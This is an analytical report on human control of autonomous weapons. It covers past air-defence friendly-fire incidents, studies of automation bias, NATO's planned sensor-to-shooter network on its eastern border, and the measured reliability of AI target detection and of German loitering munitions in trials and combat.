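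Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, explains how the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and matched it to the plane that had just taken off. A sailor checked the timetable in the dark control room and missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before that decision, while still directing a gunfight, and effectively had less than a minute to decide. His officers told him that a fighter was descending towards the ship, but the Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian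 identification signal.

The senior anti-air officer should have caught this mistake. He had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he didn't look at it and passed on what a subordinate was shouting. The captain couldn't easily check, because the large screens he relied on did not show altitude. Medical experts suggested that the subordinate had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Cox adds that when the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, the computers had already reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, which really was descending.

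Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last false report "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue.

The *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct information from the ship's Aegis system rather than trusting the system too much. Some trust was arguably misplaced on the frigate *Sides*, which had no Aegis. Her captain was tracking the same aircraft and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information.

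During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile crews relied on incorrect information from their system. On 22 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both of its crew. The operators' screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

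The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several safeguards that failed together:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture.
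- The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

The operators had only their own judgement left to rely on, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

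On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Bode and Watts give no timeline for that decision. They quote a reporter with Patriot units who described screens showing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, or that were really American aircraft. They also explain that a battery in automatic mode can fire without further human action once its operators have set it to "ready", which leaves them a few seconds to veto the launch.

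Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. A Pentagon advisory panel still called the system a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. SpaceNews reported that the same panel thought the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

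The officers may not have been ready for a greater role. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which said that some of the skills officers needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. This fits Nadibaidze's account of control declining through habit. The army had a sensible reason for choosing that training, and presumably did not intend it to weaken officers' ability to recognise friendly jets.

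Putting a person back in charge had a drawback too. After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from an air force authority before firing. Hawley said that this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

Bode and Watts studied these incidents because they went wrong, so their cases cannot show how often operators prevented a mistaken attack, or whether less automated weapons would have killed fewer people by mistake. They also list the 1983 destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a similar case, although a Soviet fighter pilot shot that airliner down after seeing it. The cases do show that an operator can have a veto and be unable to use it, so having a person at the console does not guarantee human control.

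### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads people to act on bad recommendations, as the Patriot crew did, and to miss things the machine doesn't flag. Avengers detects 70% of targets, according to ministry figures that Janes reported in August 2026, so an operator who only responds to its alerts will miss many of the rest.

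Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Russia, the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. The short training that Ukrainian soldiers need to use a drone's autonomous features may teach them just enough about AI to trust it too much.

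*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember whether an unmarked target was an enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, the same as chance.

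Neither study was designed to test soldiers, and participants' mistakes could not have killed anyone. Soldiers might be more careful, but the Patriot crews' training encouraged them to be less so. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

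### One person and several drones

An operator supervising several drones faces competing tasks. Someone flying a single drone watches the whole approach and may notice people near the target, or see that the software is tracking the wrong object. With eight drones, the operator switches to each one's screen shortly before it attacks and sees a box around a vehicle, with little idea of what happened in the previous minute.

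Average workload is a poor guide to whether the operator can cope. Suppose each drone needs one 20-second decision at a random moment within ten minutes. Eight drones then take up only 160 of the operator's 600 seconds, but there is an 88% chance that at least two decisions overlap. With four drones the chance is 34%, and with two it is 7%. These figures follow from the chance that no decisions overlap, which is (1 − (n − 1) × 20/600)ⁿ for n drones.

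When an operator faces several strike decisions at once, a drone that needs approval has to wait and may lose its target, while a drone that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead without review. A commander who keeps losing targets therefore has a reason to stop requiring approval and rely on the veto, and the operator's screen might look the same after the change.

### When decision aids improve judgement

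Without Avengers, a tired person would have to watch thirty video feeds, and would also miss tanks and misidentify tractors. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers reduces errors caused by fatigue. The ministry offers no data, but the claim is plausible, since software can check every feed continuously and leave people more time for the doubtful cases.

Better aids might also have helped in both air defence disasters. Crowe recommended that the navy look at ways to show on the large Aegis screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The British inquiry thought a better picture of the wider airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

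Somewhat blind trust in a machine can still improve results if the machine is accurate enough. Suppose an operator working alone is right 70% of the time and defers to the machine in two-thirds of disagreements, roughly as in the drone-strike experiments. If the machine is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the operator's, the operator's final accuracy rises from 70% to 83%. But when the machine is wrong, the operator's final answer is right only 23% of the time. A decision aid can therefore reduce total mistakes while the human check on the machine's own mistakes becomes quite weak.

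The case for decision aids is strongest when the machine is demonstrably more accurate than the person and the person can check its answer independently. Modern War Institute reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final approach by hand because they hit more targets that way than with the available tracking software. They can make this comparison because they see the target themselves and soon find out whether they hit it. A reviewer who classifies an object and moves on to the next alert may never learn of a mistake, such as misidentifying a school bus.

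The Cipher Brief argues that if dozens of attack drones arrive at once, waiting for a person to approve each interception could lead to more deaths than letting interceptors fire under supervision. This is fairly convincing for uncrewed targets, provided that the interceptor can tell a drone from a light aircraft, but much less so for a strike on a vehicle with people inside.

For decisions that people still make, The Cipher Brief proposes capping the number of priority alerts per person and recording how often reviewers overrule the software. It would treat approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. But reviewers would also approve nearly everything if the software were nearly always right. An army could find out whether reviewers were really checking the targets by adding known false ones to the queue, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to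 test screeners.

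## NATO's planned autonomous zone on the eastern border

NATO plans to connect sensors and weapons along its eastern border, from Finland to Romania. As in Ukraine, software would search for targets faster than people can. But one government controls Ukraine's sensors and weapons, whereas on NATO's border one country's weapon may shoot down a drone that another country's sensor detected. Those countries may have different rules about what a machine is allowed to do.

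The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) came out of work by US Army Europe and Africa and NATO's Land Command. It consists of 50 capabilities that allies would develop and connect, alongside national fortifications such as Poland's East Shield. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* stresses that it is neither a unit nor a fixed line, although early reports called it the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line.

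The best-known part of the plan is an "autonomous zone" near the border, which Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's Land Command described to Defense News as an area where only uncrewed systems operate. The name is slightly misleading and doesn't indicate how much control people would keep, because a robot vehicle that a soldier drives remotely would fit that description without being an autonomous weapon.

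### Why NATO wants machines at the border

NATO's planners are mainly worried about a quick land grab. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the development of EFDI, told Manea (2026) in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* that he expects Russia would try to seize some territory before the allies could agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to hold it.

Russia massed 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders before the 2022 invasion, under cover of exercises. Rosenberg thinks that within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending, Russia could have more troops at NATO's border than NATO has stationed there. Russia's missiles and air defences would also make it hard for NATO to bring in reinforcements. In *Statement by General Alexus G. Grynkewich* (2026), NATO's top commander gave US senators a similar warning about how quickly Russia can mass ground forces.

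Large numbers of cheap drones and robots would wear down the attackers until NATO's soldiers could fight on better terms. They would also save some of those soldiers' lives. Armies can replace drones and sensors, Rosenberg said, but "it is very difficult to replace a NATO soldier". He expects NATO to save its troops for manoeuvring and taking ground, which today's ground robots do poorly.

The last reason is speed. NATO used to rely more on threatening to punish Russia after an attack, but the war in Ukraine has shown that retaking lost land brings heavy losses. Brigadier Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told Defense News that EFDI gives an attacker a "day zero problem", because the defenders could detect and strike its forces immediately.

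Machines already at the border would not have to wait for reinforcements. This could matter a lot, since GLOBSEC's *Annual Battle Readiness on the Eastern Flank 2026* (2026) found stark differences in how quickly eastern members can authorise military movements and allied transit. However, someone would still have to authorise the machines to fire, and if that decision needs the same minister's approval as sending a brigade, drones stored at the border may respond no faster than the brigade.

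### From sensor to strike

Rosenberg divides the uncrewed zone into three layers, for detecting, disrupting and destroying an attacking force, such as a Russian armoured column moving towards the border.

*Engineering and Constructing NATO’s Technology-Forward Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Sawser, 2026), a US Army briefing, lists the sensors the line might use. Unattended ground sensors would pick up sound, vibration, heat, images and radio emissions. Tethered drones, reconnaissance robots and long-range drones would provide views from other angles.

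A shared network, which NATO calls the data backbone, would pass on what the sensors find. Each country would store its data in its own cloud but could send a detection to a neighbour, whose forces could then attack the target. Major General Christopher Norrie of the US Army described the aim as "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*).

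Software would then turn the detections into options for a commander. NATO forces already use the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, to organise battlefield data. The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack*, which relays a German newspaper's report on internal EFDI documents, describes how the system would check a drone's sighting of the column against satellite images, radar and ground sensors. The commander would then choose a drone, artillery or a rocket launcher, depending on the target's range and value. Gent also told Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, that developers were integrating large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

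NATO calls anything that acts on a target an *effector*, such as a missile, gun, jammer or armed drone. One-way attack drones and bomber drones would hit the column first to break up its advance. Longer-range weapons would then attack what was left. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Blanco, 2026) lists some that the US Army already has, including HIMARS rocket launchers and Apache helicopters.

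Sawser's slides also include drones and other machines that lay minefields. Unless the mines need a soldier to detonate them, they would explode without anyone's approval at the time, whatever rules NATO adopted for its drones.

### What "human responsibility" could mean

Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, the Land Command's deputy chief of staff for operations, explained the concept publicly in January 2026. According to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026), he said that sensors would activate drones, semi-autonomous combat vehicles, robots and automatic air defences, but that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility".

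In TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, Major Ben Schiff, the US Army's product manager for the data backbone, says that people would decide what a drone does but would not necessarily fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". The article says that a human operator would make the final decision on each strike.

Gent, however, told Defense News that the idea was for sensors to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". He told Rozouvan that NATO wanted to shorten the path from detection to response and increase the use of AI and autonomy.

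These statements could all be true. A Latvian sensor might "trigger" a Lithuanian launcher just by sending it a target, which a Lithuanian officer then approves. Or a commander might switch on an automatic weapon for the night and accept responsibility for everything it hits, without approving each shot. Both arrangements make a human responsible for the decision, but only the first keeps a human in the loop.

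Schiff's description is consistent with a person approving each strike. Gent's comments suggest that NATO is at least considering looser human control, because he named the allies' differing permissions for "autonomous sensors to fire effectors" as an obstacle. No country would need to give a sensor that permission if a person approved every shot.

Lowin's promise also covers only lethal weapons. An interceptor that destroys a drone over an empty field kills nobody, so NATO could automate much of its drone defence without breaking the promise.

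Even if a person must approve each strike, they may have little time to do so. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance puts the shortest times from detection to strike on the eastern flank at three to five minutes. The network would use some of that time to identify the target and pass it on, leaving less for the person approving the strike.

### Who may let a machine fire

Gent did not tell Defense News which allies are stricter or what their rules are. Rosenberg also lists "autonomy authorities" among the gaps NATO still has to close, but considers them solvable.

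*US Army officials want unique 'data backbone' to power NATO eastern defense* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that US commanders think the backbone could let allies share data freely while keeping control of their own operations. Keeping that control makes it easier for governments to join, but a better network would not give them the same rules, so one detection could lead to different responses on either side of a border.

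Permissions can also change with the situation. Gent pointed out that in peacetime, officers deciding whether to shoot down a stray drone have to consider where it would land. That matters much less during an invasion. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that NATO could also extend the zone eastwards before a crisis "as authorities change", and Murray said that Estonia's kill zone could conceivably be on the Russian side of the border.

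### One drone, two countries

In September 2026, Lithuania and Poland were trying to find out whether a drone that had flown through Lithuanian airspace was the one later found near the Polish coast, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania aims to deploy integrated anti-drone system by mid-2027* (2026). A shared network should make this easier by keeping a single *track* (a record of an object's position, course and identity) as the object crosses borders.

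Suppose an attack drone enters Lithuania from Belarus at 180 kilometres an hour and heads for Poland. A Lithuanian acoustic sensor detects it 15 kilometres from the Polish border, so the two countries have five minutes before it crosses. The steps below build on the outline that Gent gave Rozouvan, but the national rules are hypothetical.

1. **Detection.** The sensor records an engine. Lithuania may share the recording or only the conclusion that it came from a drone. If Poland receives only the conclusion, its officers can't check it.
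2. **Identification.** Software compares the sound with known engines and labels the object a hostile drone. Lithuania might accept that label for a warning, while Poland might want a person to confirm it by camera or radar before anyone fires.
3. **Handover.** The track reaches Poland before the drone does. Polish radar may already be following the same drone under another number, so the network has to recognise that the two tracks are one object. The *Vincennes* crew's confusion over a reassigned track number shows why this matters. Poland also has to decide whether a foreign track is enough to justify a shot or only a reason to look more closely.
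4. **Choice of effector.** The software proposes a Polish interceptor drone near the border. Poland might let the software launch it straight away and require approval only for the attack, or it might require approval for the launch as well.
5. **Decision to fire.** If the interceptor would hit the drone over Poland, the decision is Poland's. If it would do so over Lithuania, Poland has to agree to fire and Lithuania has to accept a foreign weapon in its airspace and wreckage on its land.
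6. **Breaking off.** A Lithuanian operator now realises that the "drone" is a light aircraft. The countries need to have agreed whether that operator can stop the Polish interceptor or can only warn someone in Poland.

In this example, there is enough time for human approval. If a Lithuanian operator and a Polish officer each take a minute, and the network takes another 30 seconds, the drone flies 7.5 kilometres and is still over Lithuania. But a cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour would cover the 15 kilometres in about 68 seconds. The case for letting software fire without human approval is therefore much stronger against fast missiles than against slow drones.

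The two governments could save time by agreeing on rules in advance. For example, they might allow an interceptor to attack any object in a certain area once two kinds of sensor had identified it as uncrewed.

A shared system could also leave a gap in human control that neither country intended. The Lithuanian operator might confirm the track believing that this only issues a warning, while Poland's rules allow automatic fire on a confirmed track. Each country could then truthfully say that a person was involved, although nobody had decided to shoot at that particular object. It is even harder to say who would be legally responsible.

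### What exists and what is planned

General Christopher Donahue, then commander of US Army Europe and Africa, announced the concept at a conference in Wiesbaden, Germany, in July 2025. By that October, the US Army and its partners were using Maven and training Polish and Romanian soldiers to use drone interceptors, according to Army Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new Eastern Flank Deterrence* (2025). Rosenberg says that several Merops systems, which use drones to shoot down other drones, have since gone to countries including Poland and Romania. Poland and the Baltic states are also installing obstacles, sensors and counter-drone equipment. Parts of the system are therefore in the field, but they may not yet work together.

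NATO and the US Army have tested other parts in exercises. Two of the US-linked trials appear in *Deterrence at the Edge* (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 2025) and *Army secretary highlights UAS marketplace, acquisition reform at Eurosatory 2026* (U.S. Army, 2026). *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the most recent NATO series.

| Date | Place | What the forces tested | Source |
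|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Lithuania | Uncrewed ground vehicles and counter-drone equipment with German forces | Defense News |
| Late 2025 | Nowa Dęba, Poland, and Putlos, Germany | Layers of sensors and weapons | Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance |
| December 2025 | Finland | Connections between systems | Defense News |
| March 2026 | Estonia | Rapid sharing of air surveillance data | U.S. Army |
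| May 2026 | Latvia | Uncrewed ground vehicles, and sensors linked to effectors at national level | Defense News, Rozouvan |
| October 2026 | Latvia | The digital backbone, targeting software and layered drone defences | Cazalet |

Connecting equipment from several countries is difficult even without disagreements about permission. Major Ben Johnston, a British officer working with US air defenders, told an audience in June that "Joint is hard, multinational is much harder", partly because countries do not fully meet common technical standards (Watkins, 2026, *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*).

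The cross-border part is the least mature. In May 2026, the data backbone was still "in design and development", according to Gent. NATO planned its first test of a shot that relies on another country's data by the end of the year. It is unclear whether that test has taken place.

The full autonomous zone is still a plan. In January, Bondarieva and Tyshchenko (2026) reported in *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* that NATO hoped to implement the wider concept, including larger weapons stocks in the border states, by the end of 2027. In May, NATO was still working out how deep the zone should be, because that depends on the terrain. Rosenberg sees industry as the main bottleneck, since allies cannot yet build enough of these systems cheaply or replace them quickly.

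NATO officers presented a narrower goal in December 2026. Adamowski (2026), in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, reports that EFDI is moving towards an initial counter-drone capability in 2027. Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun said developers had completed a milestone for the common platform, according to Teige (2026) in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, relaying a Defense News report, said the first group consists of Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria.

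Starting with drones may let NATO postpone the dispute over permissions. Teige says the intended benefit is shared warnings and a common picture of the airspace. Allies could have both by 2027 while each country still decides for itself whether to fire.

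## Reliability of autonomous weapons under operational conditions

How much authority NATO members should give autonomous weapons depends partly on how often they go wrong. A drone that misses its target or never takes off wastes money and may leave soldiers exposed. A drone can also work as its engineers intended and destroy the wrong target. Armies and manufacturers publish some figures on missed targets but almost none on wrongly chosen ones.

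### When the software misreads a scene

An object detector learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which may not be the objects themselves. If most of the tanks in the training footage stand in muddy fields, the detector may treat mud as evidence of a tank. If the test images come from the same fields, nobody will notice the error during testing.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much networks rely on the background when identifying vehicles, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network that was shown only the ground around each vehicle, with the vehicle blanked out, still named the right type 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Shaya then trained a network on two simple scenes. It was 97% accurate on fresh images of those scenes but only 23% accurate in places it had never seen. A version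 that was shown only the vehicles reached 31% in the new places, so the background had reduced the full version's accuracy there. Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward viewing angle, averaging 57% when that angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees.

These percentages don't carry over directly, because naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than telling a tank from a car, and strike drones in Ukraine mostly use cameras. The most worrying result for a weapon is that when a few vehicle types had no training images from the angle used in the test, the network mostly misclassified them as types that did. A detector trained without images of a particular farm machine might likewise label it as the most similar military vehicle in its training data.

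Bad weather hides the details a detector relies on, so it may score a real tank below the detection threshold or a blurred shape above it. According to CSIS, Ukraine has introduced AI in small steps partly because of sensor malfunctions in harsh weather and trouble tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker et al., 2026) describes a test of a detector trained on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its performance fell substantially on photographs of vehicles camouflaged with branches, netting and coverings meant to defeat several kinds of sensor, even though most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The camouflaged vehicles included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, and a drone that confused those two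 could attack its own side.

The team recovered part of the loss by using an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the detection score, which runs from 0 to 100, by 20 points for branches and 14 for netting, but only about 4 for the more sophisticated coverings. Engineers can therefore prepare a detector for a disguise they expect, if they can produce realistic examples of it.

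Decoys deliberately exploit the same weakness. A decoy tank needs only the outline or heat pattern that the detector learned, even if it wouldn't fool a person standing next to it. CSIS reports, without giving success rates, that Ukrainian software can recognise some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but needs constant new data as the enemy adapts.

Researchers have also designed paint patterns that confuse detectors, but decoys such as a plywood tank with a heater inside are probably the bigger problem for now. The patterns seem fragile so far. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that strong sunlight, darkness, fog and rain weakened its patterns, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that part of its method works less well in views from the ground.

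An enemy could also corrupt the training data, a hazard Blanchard and colleagues list as "data poisoning". According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers can draw training images from social media, where Russians can also post pictures.

### Lost navigation, broken parts and bad connections

A drone that navigates by matching the ground to stored images can fail to find a match when cloud hides the ground or when snow or shelling has changed it. Between matches, the drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the errors build up. A heading error of three degrees puts it about a kilometre off course after 20 kilometres, so it may look for targets over the wrong village even if its target detector works perfectly.

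DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) gives a reporter's eyewitness account of a mission near Pokrovsk. The crew was flying the HX-2, a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, and had picked the day for its weather. The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. After takeoff, the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew aborted the flight. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck.

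The crew's commander also said that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but can't tell whether one has already been destroyed. A group of such drones could all strike the same wreck.

Most hardware faults stop an attack, which is safer for bystanders than an attack on the wrong target. However, an armed drone that loses power or control may still injure people where it comes down.

An autonomous weapon can fail even when every part works as its designers specified. For example, if the navigation unit keeps reporting its last known position while it looks for a new match, and the search program treats that position as current, the search starts in the wrong place. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies to autonomous weapons the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly linked systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. There is little public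 evidence of such failures in drones. The better-documented cases come from air defence, such as the reassigned track number that confused the *Vincennes* crew. NATO's cross-border network would create many more connections where such failures could occur.

### A good detector can still choose badly

Most objects in a landscape are not valid targets, so even a low false-alarm rate can cause a weapon to select more invalid targets than valid ones. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

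A drone searches a district containing 1,000 objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and tanks, of which ten are valid targets. Its detector finds 95% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 valid targets and 19.8 of the other 990 objects. About two thirds of the objects it flags are therefore not valid targets, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate.

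The commander can improve these odds by narrowing the search, but only with good information about where the targets are:

| Search area | Objects | Valid targets | Valid objects flagged | Invalid objects flagged | Share of choices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| A fifth of the district, picked at random | 200 | 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 68% |
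| A road where scouts have seen tanks | 200 | 8 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 34% |
| A wood with few civilian objects | 50 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 10% |
| The same wood after the tanks leave and other vehicles replace them | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Cutting the area at random reduces the number of mistakes but not the share of flagged objects that are mistakes. In the wood, only one in ten of the objects the same software flags is a mistake while the tanks are there, but once they drive away, every object it flags is a mistake. A limit on area therefore works best when combined with a limit on time.

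A stricter threshold also reduces the share of wrong targets. If the detector flagged only 0.2% of invalid objects and found 70% of the valid ones, 22% of the objects it flagged across the whole district would be invalid. An army that sets a stricter threshold to protect civilians has to accept that the drone will miss more tanks.

The 2% is also unlikely to stay fixed. Shaya's results suggest that a detector's error rate can rise sharply in an unfamiliar place, and the commander may not know it has. A small search area also protects no one if it is full of civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators confined the drone in Zaporizhzhia to a single petrol station, and the drone still killed three people.

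### The same fault in every drone

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day and each has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target because of its own defect, such as a scratched lens. About ten will do so on a typical day, and the number will rarely exceed 20. Now suppose the drones have no physical defects but share a software fault, and the conditions on any given day have a 1% chance of triggering it in all of them. The long-run average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but they all occur on about one day in 100, when all 1,000 drones attack wrong targets.

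If autonomous weapons made a thousand errors at once, their operators would not have time to investigate and ground the fleet, as they would after ten scattered errors. A neighbouring state could also mistake the errors for a deliberate attack.

Shared software also weakens cross-checks. If two detectors each wrongly flag 2% of invalid objects and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only 0.04% of those objects. Two copies of the same detector, given the same image, will make the same mistake, so the second can't catch the first's errors. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can use it against every drone running the same software until an update arrives.

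Drones that look different may share software. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies selling it in modules that fit small FPV drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. Individual products are spreading too. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025) reported that a planned second factory could raise production of the German HX-2 drone to about 2,500 a month. Germany is also buying the Virtus, a loitering munition, from the Berlin start-up Stark. The Virtus has reached Denmark as well, where a first army unit has completed its training, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

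Buying from several companies limits the damage one fault can do. Germany split its order partly to avoid relying on a single supplier, according to ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), which reproduces a Politico report. This protection would be weaker if the companies trained their detectors on the same footage.

One large advantage of shared software is that once engineers understand a fault, they can remove it from every drone with a single update, whereas retraining a thousand pilots could take months.

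### German attack drones in trials and combat

The HX-2 and Virtus both use AI to guide themselves to a target, but under German plans and in Ukrainian practice, a person decides whether to strike. Their record therefore provides some evidence about the reliability of launch, navigation and terminal guidance, but very little about that of a drone that selects targets unsupervised.

In November 2026, Germany's military procurement office announced that two loitering munitions, the HX-2 and Virtus, had passed live-fire tests at Meppen, in north-western Germany. The office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates, as Höller (2026) notes in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. The tests covered the final approach and the effect of the warhead, and did not certify the weapons for service. The office dated the tests to the week of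 9 November, but Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) says that Virtus had already passed this phase in late August. A third loitering munition, Rheinmetall's FV-014, will go through qualification later because Germany bought it later.

A year earlier, Virtus had missed on all four attempts in trials in Kenya and Germany, according to The Jerusalem Post. In Germany, one drone veered off course and came down in a wood after its battery caught fire. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain at the Kenyan exercise, and quotes people in the industry, including Stark's competitors, who regarded such failures as a normal part of development. Stark replied, in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, that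 progress comes from "testing often, learning quickly".

The HX-2 drone did much better in trials than at the front. In *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, Kohanets and Frolova relay reports that it hit with all 17 launches at Munster in October 2025. In combat in Ukraine, it scored five hits in 14 missions, according to German defence ministry information seen by Politico. UNITED24 Media reports that it did well again when US soldiers used it at an exercise in Lithuania in June 2026.

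| Date | Setting | Weapon | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Trial at Munster, Germany | HX-2 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Kohanets and Frolova |
| October 2025 | Trials in Germany and Kenya | Virtus | 0 hits in 4 attempts | The Jerusalem Post |
| 2025 | Combat in Ukraine | HX-2 | 5 hits in 14 missions | ECCI |
| By December 2025 | German tests | HX-2 and Virtus | Hit rate above 90%, according to Germany's chief of defence | Kohanets and Frolova |
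| June 2026 | US Army exercise in Lithuania | HX-2 | 15 hits and 2 near-misses with 17 drones | UNITED24 Media |
| August and November 2026 | Live-fire tests at Meppen | HX-2 and Virtus | Both passed, rates undisclosed | Höller, Großwald |

Helsing says that 14 missions are too few to judge the HX-2. The sample is small enough that the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 16% and 61%. But if the rate had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits would have been about one in 800,000. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between trials and combat, and either the conditions or the drones must have been different.

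The ministry's information attributed most of the failures to technical problems, such as unstable video and limits in acquiring targets, whereas Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames them on Russian jamming. According to a German presentation described by Bloomberg and relayed by Espreso, only 25% of the HX-2 drones in one regiment's front-line tests launched successfully, and some of the planned AI functions were missing. Helsing rejected many of these findings, and the defence ministry said that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Kyiv Post.

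More recent combat evidence is weak. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* cites soldiers in a Ukrainian state media video who reported that about 80% of launches hit. Yet Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown at the front in large enough numbers for a fundamental assessment. The company's earlier drone, the HF-1, also started poorly, but a Ukrainian sergeant told DW that after improvements it hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. Early failures and test-range successes are therefore both poor guides to how a drone will perform a year later.

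### Testing and software updates

The drones at Meppen had to hit designated targets, so the trials could not measure how often the software would mistakenly select a civilian vehicle such as a school bus. Measuring that would take many more attempts, because even 17 hits in 17 launches are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%. To be 95% confident that a weapon chooses the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without an error.

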